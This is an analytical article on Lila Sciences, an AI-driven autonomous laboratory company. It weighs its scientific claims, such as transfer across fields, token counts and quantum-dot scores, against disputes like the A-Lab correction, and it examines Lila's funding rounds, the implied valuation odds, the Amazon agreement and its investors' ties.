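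The A-Lab's team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had made none. They argued that the software had misread many of the samples' X-ray patterns and had treated some known compounds as new, because it predicted ordered arrangements of atoms for compounds that are actually disordered. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and granted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The journal later published a correction, which Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*. It redefined "novel" as new to the prediction system and removed a compound that was already in the training data.

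Neither dispute involved Lila, but the A-Lab's error would be especially damaging to a system like Lila's. Lila rewards its model when an experiment succeeds. If software misreads a failed experiment as a success, the model is rewarded for a mistake and becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning behind it. Each science has its own measurements and ways to misread them, so a general laboratory needs reliable automatic interpretation in every field it enters. Gómez-Bombarelli called the A-Lab paper a turning point in how other scientists judge AI work.

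Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, most of them at American laboratories and universities, cite Lila and the materials start-up Periodic Labs among well-funded efforts that had published little peer-reviewed validation. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case of an AI agent making a genuinely new discovery end to end, including confirming it by experiment.

### How much faster planning can help

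Even a perfect planner has to wait for the experiment. Suppose, as an invented example, that one turn of a closed loop takes ten days, with two days of planning and eight of physical work. If AI makes the planning instant, the cycle still takes eight days, which is only 1.25 times as fast. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the cycle spent on planning, and *s* is how many times faster planning becomes. If *p* is 0.2, the speed-up of the whole cycle approaches 1/0.8, or 1.25, as *s* grows without limit.

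The formula describes the length of one cycle and leaves out two large advantages of an automated laboratory. The first is that it can run many experiments in parallel, so fifty simultaneous cycles yield fifty times as many results, although each cycle still takes eight days. The second is that better choices of experiments may reduce the number of cycles needed. If the number falls from 40 to 10, the project takes 80 days instead of 400, a fivefold gain. Lila is relying mainly on better choices of experiments, and Beam said he prefers quick successive rounds to one huge, noisy batch.

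Engineers can shorten the physical work as well, but how far depends on the science. Some electrochemical measurements take a minute, but cells need time to make protein. Beam said "you can't make the ribosome go faster", referring to the part of the cell that makes protein. In the self-building laboratory's quantum-dot experiment, the plate had to sit at 60°C for eight hours, no matter how quickly the agents planned. A large speed-up in catalyst research is therefore weak evidence that Lila can achieve the same in drug discovery.

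### The bitter lesson and the 10 trillion tokens

Lila's case for breadth rests on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods that take advantage of more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Beam (2026) applies this to laboratories. He argues that AI developers have largely used up the text on the internet, and that experiments can supply endless new data. He adds that experimental results can be used to reward a model for correct answers, as automatic checks already are in mathematics and coding.

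The analogy is weaker on cost, since each laboratory result uses up materials and machine time. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that materials science has too little data, and synthesis is too complicated, for the approach that worked with images and language. They think AI needs to be combined with deep chemical insight. Lila can answer that its factories exist to produce more data. It also applies the lesson less strictly than its slogans suggest, since Gómez-Bombarelli is happy for the general model to call specialised programs to fold proteins or generate crystal structures.

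Lila says it has accumulated more than 10 trillion scientific tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Diamandis, an investor, predicted in Metatrends that by the end of 2026 the collection would be more than twice the size of the internet data used to train leading models. He put that data at roughly 15 trillion tokens, so his forecast implies more than 30 trillion for Lila. To meet it, Lila would need to triple its total between April and the end of the year, but in July the interviewers and Beam were still discussing 10 trillion.

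The comparison also understates how much text modern models are trained on. NVIDIA (2026) trained a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on more than 20 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Beam himself put the usual range at 15 to 30 trillion. Lila's 10 trillion is between a quarter and two-thirds of the text used to train one modern model. Even 30 trillion would be less than Alibaba's total, and far from double it.

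The token count is also a poor guide to how much Lila has measured. Beam explained that the tokens are mostly records of the model's reasoning, a mixture of English, commands to tools and experimental feedback. Even if Lila had run 100 million experiments, 10 trillion tokens would average 100,000 per experiment, about the length of a novel, while the measurement itself might be a single number. The reasoning may still be valuable. Beam says that experimentally checked reasoning is almost absent from the internet, and that showing a model some of it immediately improves the model. The number of independent experiments in each science would better indicate what the model could have learned.

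### Evidence for transfer, and the quantum-dot score

The Latent Space hosts asked Beam about a well-known puzzle from Sri Kosuri of the biotechnology company Octant Bio. A company needs data to train a drug-discovery model, but once it has the data, why does it need the model? Beam agreed that this is a problem within a narrow field. But he said a model trained across many fields needs less data in each new one, and sometimes none if the field is close to those it was trained on. He said coding models improved because their training data also included Shakespeare and recipes.

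Gómez-Bombarelli gave the most specific example, saying that models Lila had trained on small-molecule drugs also reasoned well about metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide. This is plausible, but the two fields are closely related, since the frameworks consist of metal atoms joined by organic molecules much like those that drug chemists study. Lila also builds on models already trained on much of the scientific literature, presumably including many papers on these frameworks. Without a comparison model that had no drug training, nobody can tell how much the drug data contributed.

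Beam claims more broadly that Lila's general model often beats its own single-science models when both train on the same number of examples. If Lila published that comparison field by field, it would be the best evidence for transfer so far. But when a host asked what connects quantum dots with protein design, Beam replied that the same platform does both. Shared equipment doesn't show that the model learned anything about one subject from the other. He also said projects have become faster as the platform matured, but practice and extra instruments could explain the speedup.

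Lila further trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the tuned model reached 61% accuracy in designing quantum-dot recipes. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run.

The significance of the 61% figure depends on what counts as a correct recipe. Making the dots and measuring their colour is a much harder test than matching an answer in a file, and a tolerance of five nanometres is stricter than one of fifty. GPT-6 Astra is a strong baseline, but the original Nemotron model is more useful for judging Lila, because the gap between it and Lila's version shows what Lila's training added. A comparison with an experienced quantum-dot chemist would also be useful.

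However it is scored, the result is evidence for specialisation. NVIDIA (2026) promoted further training as a way to adapt its model to particular scientific tasks when it announced the release, and Lila appears to have done this well. Testing generality would require training the model on proteins, catalysts and coatings but not quantum dots, then checking whether its quantum-dot recipes still improved.

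Quantum dots are also a convenient subject because Lila makes them from liquids in a modified liquid-handling robot, and their colour gives a quick, clear measurement. Visitors pick a colour, and the machine tries to make matching dots during a tour of about an hour and a half. Gómez-Bombarelli said Lila has sometimes added chemicals that were new to the model. This tests adaptability within one kind of chemistry, and Lila could turn the demonstration into a proper experiment by publishing every attempt, including the failures.

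### General-purpose models in biology

General-purpose models have produced biological results without a laboratory like Lila's. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a team of AI agents that designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers made the nanobodies and confirmed that they bound to variants of the virus. Other systems proposed new uses for existing drugs and a treatment for an eye disease, and later laboratory tests supported these proposals. In every case, people chose the problem and ran the physical experiments.

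In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI went further by using models it had not built specifically for biology. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound, compared with 20% for Chai Discovery's antibodies, but the two companies used different targets and tests.

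These results make Lila's belief in broad models more plausible. A model that writes software and essays can also design a protein that works in a test tube, which many biologists would have doubted a few years ago. The results also make Lila's advantage less certain, because OpenAI achieved them without training on 10 trillion tokens of laboratory reasoning. The quantum-dot score suggests that such training can still cheaply beat a leading general model on a suitable task. But Lila would have to keep that lead each time OpenAI or Google released a better model, and in enough fields to justify building laboratories for all of them. Its competitors could also rent laboratory time, since Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that commercial laboratories now offer credible remote experiments that a program can control.

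## Whether the valuation fits what Lila has shown

Laboratories for several sciences are expensive, and Lila has raised money quickly to build them. It had raised $550 million by October 2025, when investors valued it at just over $1.3 billion. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, at a valuation more than six times as high.

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
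|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $200 million seed round, led by Flagship | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | $235 million, first part of the Series A round | About $1.23 billion |
| October 2025 | $115 million more, making the Series A $350 million | Over $1.3 billion |
| June 2026 | About $2 billion, in reported talks | About $8.5 billion before the new money |

The September figures come from Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025), and the October figures from Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). The account of the June talks comes from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). They said CalPERS (the pension fund for California's public employees) and NVentures (the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia) would anchor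 the round. Lila and CalPERS declined to comment.

The round does not appear to have closed. In December, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Lila was still in talks at a much higher valuation, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*. The price could still change, or the deal could fall through.

The $8.5 billion is a pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new investment. Adding the $2 billion investment gives a post-money valuation of $10.5 billion, and the new investors would own about 19% of the company. The $8.5 billion is about 6.5 times the October 2025 valuation of $1.3 billion. Using $10.5 billion for this comparison would count the new cash as growth. New cash probably accounts for most of the small rise between September and October 2025, since $1.23 billion plus $115 million is about $1.35 billion.

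### The chance of success that the price implies

Moderna, Flagship's biggest success, passed $100 billion in value in 2021, though it was worth less than a fifth of that by the end of 2025. Suppose Lila will end up worth either $100 billion or nothing. If the payoff were immediate, an investor buying at a $10.5 billion valuation would break even on average with a 10.5% chance of Lila reaching that $100 billion.

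In practice Lila would probably sell more shares along the way, which would shrink each earlier investor's portion of the company. This is dilution. The investor would also wait years for the payoff, and could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. The break-even chance is then:

chance = price × (1 + r)^T / (payoff × (1 − d))

*r* is the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere, *T* is the number of years, and *d* is the fraction of the company that later investors will own. If later investors take 30%, the chance rises from 10.5% to 15%. If the investor also waits eight years and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, it rises to about 32%.

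At the October 2025 price, the same assumptions require only about a 4% chance. An investor who thought that price was fair would have to believe Lila's prospects had improved about eightfold in eight months, or that the potential payoff had grown. The $2 billion would account for some of the improvement, since it would pay for more laboratories. Outsiders could see little of the rest, because Lila had published almost no data by June. Investors often see confidential results before they commit, so CalPERS and Nvidia may know of better evidence.

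The example is pessimistic in one respect, because Lila would still own laboratories, software and perhaps some valuable drugs if it fell short of its goal. If what remained were worth $3 billion, the required chance of success would fall slightly, to about 30%. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. With such shares, the new investors could recover their full $2 billion if Lila later sold for $4 billion, while an ordinary 19% stake would bring them only $760 million. The $10.5 billion figure prices every share as if it had the same protection, so it probably overstates the company's value.

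### Customers, revenue and the Amazon agreement

Lila is private and does not publish accounts. Sacra (2026), a research firm that profiles private companies, describes two Lila services. Catalyst gives a customer's scientists access to Lila's AI and laboratories. In Creation, Lila runs the whole search and delivers tested molecules or materials, sometimes as the basis for a new company. Sacra gives no revenue figure, but expects Lila to keep much less of each dollar of sales than a software company would, because Lila has to equip and staff laboratories. Lila will have to pay for those laboratories even if they open before it has enough customers.

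A fast-growing software company might sell for ten times its annual revenue. At that multiple, Lila would need about $1 billion in annual revenue to be worth $10.5 billion.

The agreement with Amazon is a useful indication of what a large customer will pay. Amazon has committed up to $100 million to Discovery Labs, the materials programme it launched in December 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *亞馬遜擬投1億美元 AI機器人找材料* (范, 2026), the programme has nine initial projects, including coolants for data centres, catalysts that turn plant material into fuel, coatings for plastic-free packaging, and materials that reduce errors in quantum computers.

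It is unclear how much of the $100 million Lila will receive. 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, reported that Amazon would pay Lila up to the full amount to use its platform. But Newsroom America, summarising Amazon's announcement, describes the money as a commitment to the programme, which also involves Amazon's own research teams and cloud computing. Lila's share could therefore be much smaller. Some of that share will probably return to Amazon, since Lila's main cloud provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS).

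Even if Lila received the full $100 million over five years, it would earn $20 million a year, about 2% of the $1 billion in the example above. That would be a good contract for a three-year-old company, but Lila would need about fifty like it to reach $1 billion a year.

Lila may also earn little from any discovery that succeeds. Faisal, citing Reuters, writes that Amazon will own the discoveries "through a perpetual licence", while 范, also citing Reuters, writes that the intellectual property will belong to Amazon. If Amazon owns the patent on a coolant that every data centre wants, Lila may get only its fee, but it might be able to license the coolant to everyone else if Amazon just has a permanent right to use it.

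Sacra describes Lila's business as a flywheel, in which each customer's experiments improve the AI and the better AI attracts more customers. But 范 reports that AWS and Lila are building a cloud environment that keeps different research teams' data separate, which drug makers and chemical companies would insist on. If this separation also prevents Lila from training its models on customers' results, a new customer would bring in revenue without making the AI much better.

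AWS plans to offer the system to other companies from the second half of 2027. Those sales could matter far more than Amazon's own projects, and they would show whether companies without a cloud business to promote will pay for Lila's work.

### What investors pay for similar companies

Investors have valued several of Lila's rivals highly. Warp Sciences, which plans to make and test molecules for drug companies, emerged from secrecy on 22 October 2026 with $215 million at a post-money valuation of $865 million. It had about 20 employees and no disclosed customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). CuspAI, a British company that uses AI to design materials, was in talks in June 2026 to raise about $400 million at $2.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *Jeff Bezos is backing a two-year-old Cambridge AI lab*. Periodic Labs,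 founded by researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, raised $300 million in September 2025, according to Hu's *Superintelligence Startup Lila Science Scores $1.3 Billion Valuation*.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that belongs to Google's parent, had raised $5 billion by November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn to advance drug pipeline*. That is more than twice what Lila is seeking. Isomorphic works only on drugs and has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly.

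By these standards Lila's reported valuation is high but not bizarre. It is about 12 times Warp's, though Lila has working laboratories, results in monkeys and far more staff. But investors set all these valuations in private deals during the same period of enthusiasm for AI, so all of these companies could be overvalued.

Recursion, whose shares trade publicly, is a less flattering comparison. It combines large automated biology laboratories with AI models and enormous computing power, and in late 2024 it merged with Exscientia, another AI drug company. Its shares sold for $18 when it went public in April 2021 and traded for less than a third of that at the end of 2025. Biotechnology shares did badly for much of this period, so the fall doesn't only reflect investors' opinion of Recursion's method. But it does show that a company with robots, data and AI models can lose its investors most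 of their money.

### Doubts about earning money from discoveries

Susan Schofer, a partner at the venture firm SOSV, wants companies that search for materials with AI to show first steps towards something new and a way to earn money from it. That standard is fairly lenient, since it doesn't demand a finished product. Lila's cell therapy is arguably a first step in medicine, but Schofer was talking about materials, and Lila has published no measurements of its catalysts or carbon-capture compounds. The Amazon agreement shows that Lila can charge for searching, but not yet that it can earn money from what it finds.

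Rosie Bradbury of PitchBook, which tracks private investment, has written about the difficulty of selling materials discovered with AI. Amazon gave some of the reasons when it launched Discovery Labs, saying that a material can pass a laboratory test and then prove too expensive, wear out too quickly or be impossible to make in large quantities. A manufacturer may also have to alter its production line to use it. Amazon's programme addresses this by counting a material as a discovery only once it works in real use, and supplying the data centres and packaging lines to test it. Lila will need similar help from customers in other industries.

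Drugs can bring in much more money, but Axios has pointed to poor returns so far across the whole field of AI drug discovery. Recursion, for example, dropped its most advanced drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. But Insilico Medicine reported in 2025 that a drug it had found and designed with AI improved lung capacity in a small trial of patients with lung fibrosis. That December, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, for which it had paid $4 billion upfront, succeeded in two late-stage trials. People disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug, because its inventors designed it partly with physics-based software.

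One or two such drugs could pay for a great deal of failed research. Five sales like Capstan's, at the full $2.1 billion, would match Lila's reported valuation before costs. If Lila can develop such therapies as cheaply as it claims, expecting five sales is not absurd, but Capstan already had a therapy in human trials when it was sold.

### Investors who have other ties to Lila

Flagship founded Lila, and Flagship's founder is Lila's chairman. The firm led the seed round and invested again in the Series A, so when it praises Lila it is promoting its own investment. Analog Devices, a chipmaker, joined the Series A "as part of Flagship's existing partnership", according to Goodwin (2025), Lila's law firm. Amazon's AWS announced a collaboration with Flagship in April 2026. In *Flagship Pioneering and AWS Announce Collaboration to Accelerate Drug Discovery*, Amazon cited its earlier work with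 Lila as a success.

Nvidia owns part of Lila and sells the kind of chips that Lila needs to train its models. Money that Nvidia invests may return to it as sales, so Nvidia could profit from a deal that would be bad for an ordinary investor. Nvidia also benefits when Lila shows that an Nvidia model can beat an OpenAI model on a scientific task.

The investors may still be sincere, and they would lose money if Lila failed. Two outside firms, Braidwell and Collective Global, led the Series A together, which is better evidence for the valuation than a price set by Flagship alone. An investment by CalPERS would be stronger evidence still, because a pension fund has no chips or cloud computing to sell, but so far only unnamed people have reported its role in the new round.

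### Lila's case for a high price

Von Maltzahn attributes the poor record of AI drug companies to their mining old data, and says Lila makes new data. The difference matters because published results leave out most failures and laboratories measure things in different ways, so a model trained on those results may learn patterns that come from how they were reported and measured. Lila can choose the experiments that would most improve its model and record every result, good or bad.

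But Recursion also spent years making its own data in automated laboratories, so von Maltzahn's argument explains the failures of only some earlier companies. Lila could reply that Recursion relied heavily on pictures of cells, whereas Lila's system covers several sciences and lets the AI choose each next experiment. That difference may prove decisive, but investors would be paying for it before Lila had shown that learning in one science helps much in another.

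Lila also plans to avoid paying for clinical trials, the most expensive part of drug development. It expects to earn money from partners, licences and new companies, and Hu's article quotes the plan to leave later work to "partners of Lila and startups that are on a Lila platform". Lila would then hold small stakes in many projects, but whoever takes the risk of a trial usually keeps most of the profit. A modest royalty on a successful drug might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Lila would need many successes to justify $10.5 billion this way.

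Investors have other reasons to pay for a company that works in many fields. If catalysts disappoint, Lila's laboratories can work on medicines or coatings, which a company built around one drug cannot do. According to Sacra, some of the Series A investors also saw a strategic use for Lila in the United States, helping to find materials for computing, energy and infrastructure. One of them was IQT, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Such agencies may pay well for a domestic supplier even if others are cheaper.

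Von Maltzahn's record probably also helps. Nangia reports that the ten companies von Maltzahn co-founded before Lila had reached a combined market value of $10 billion. The valuation under discussion for Lila alone is slightly higher.
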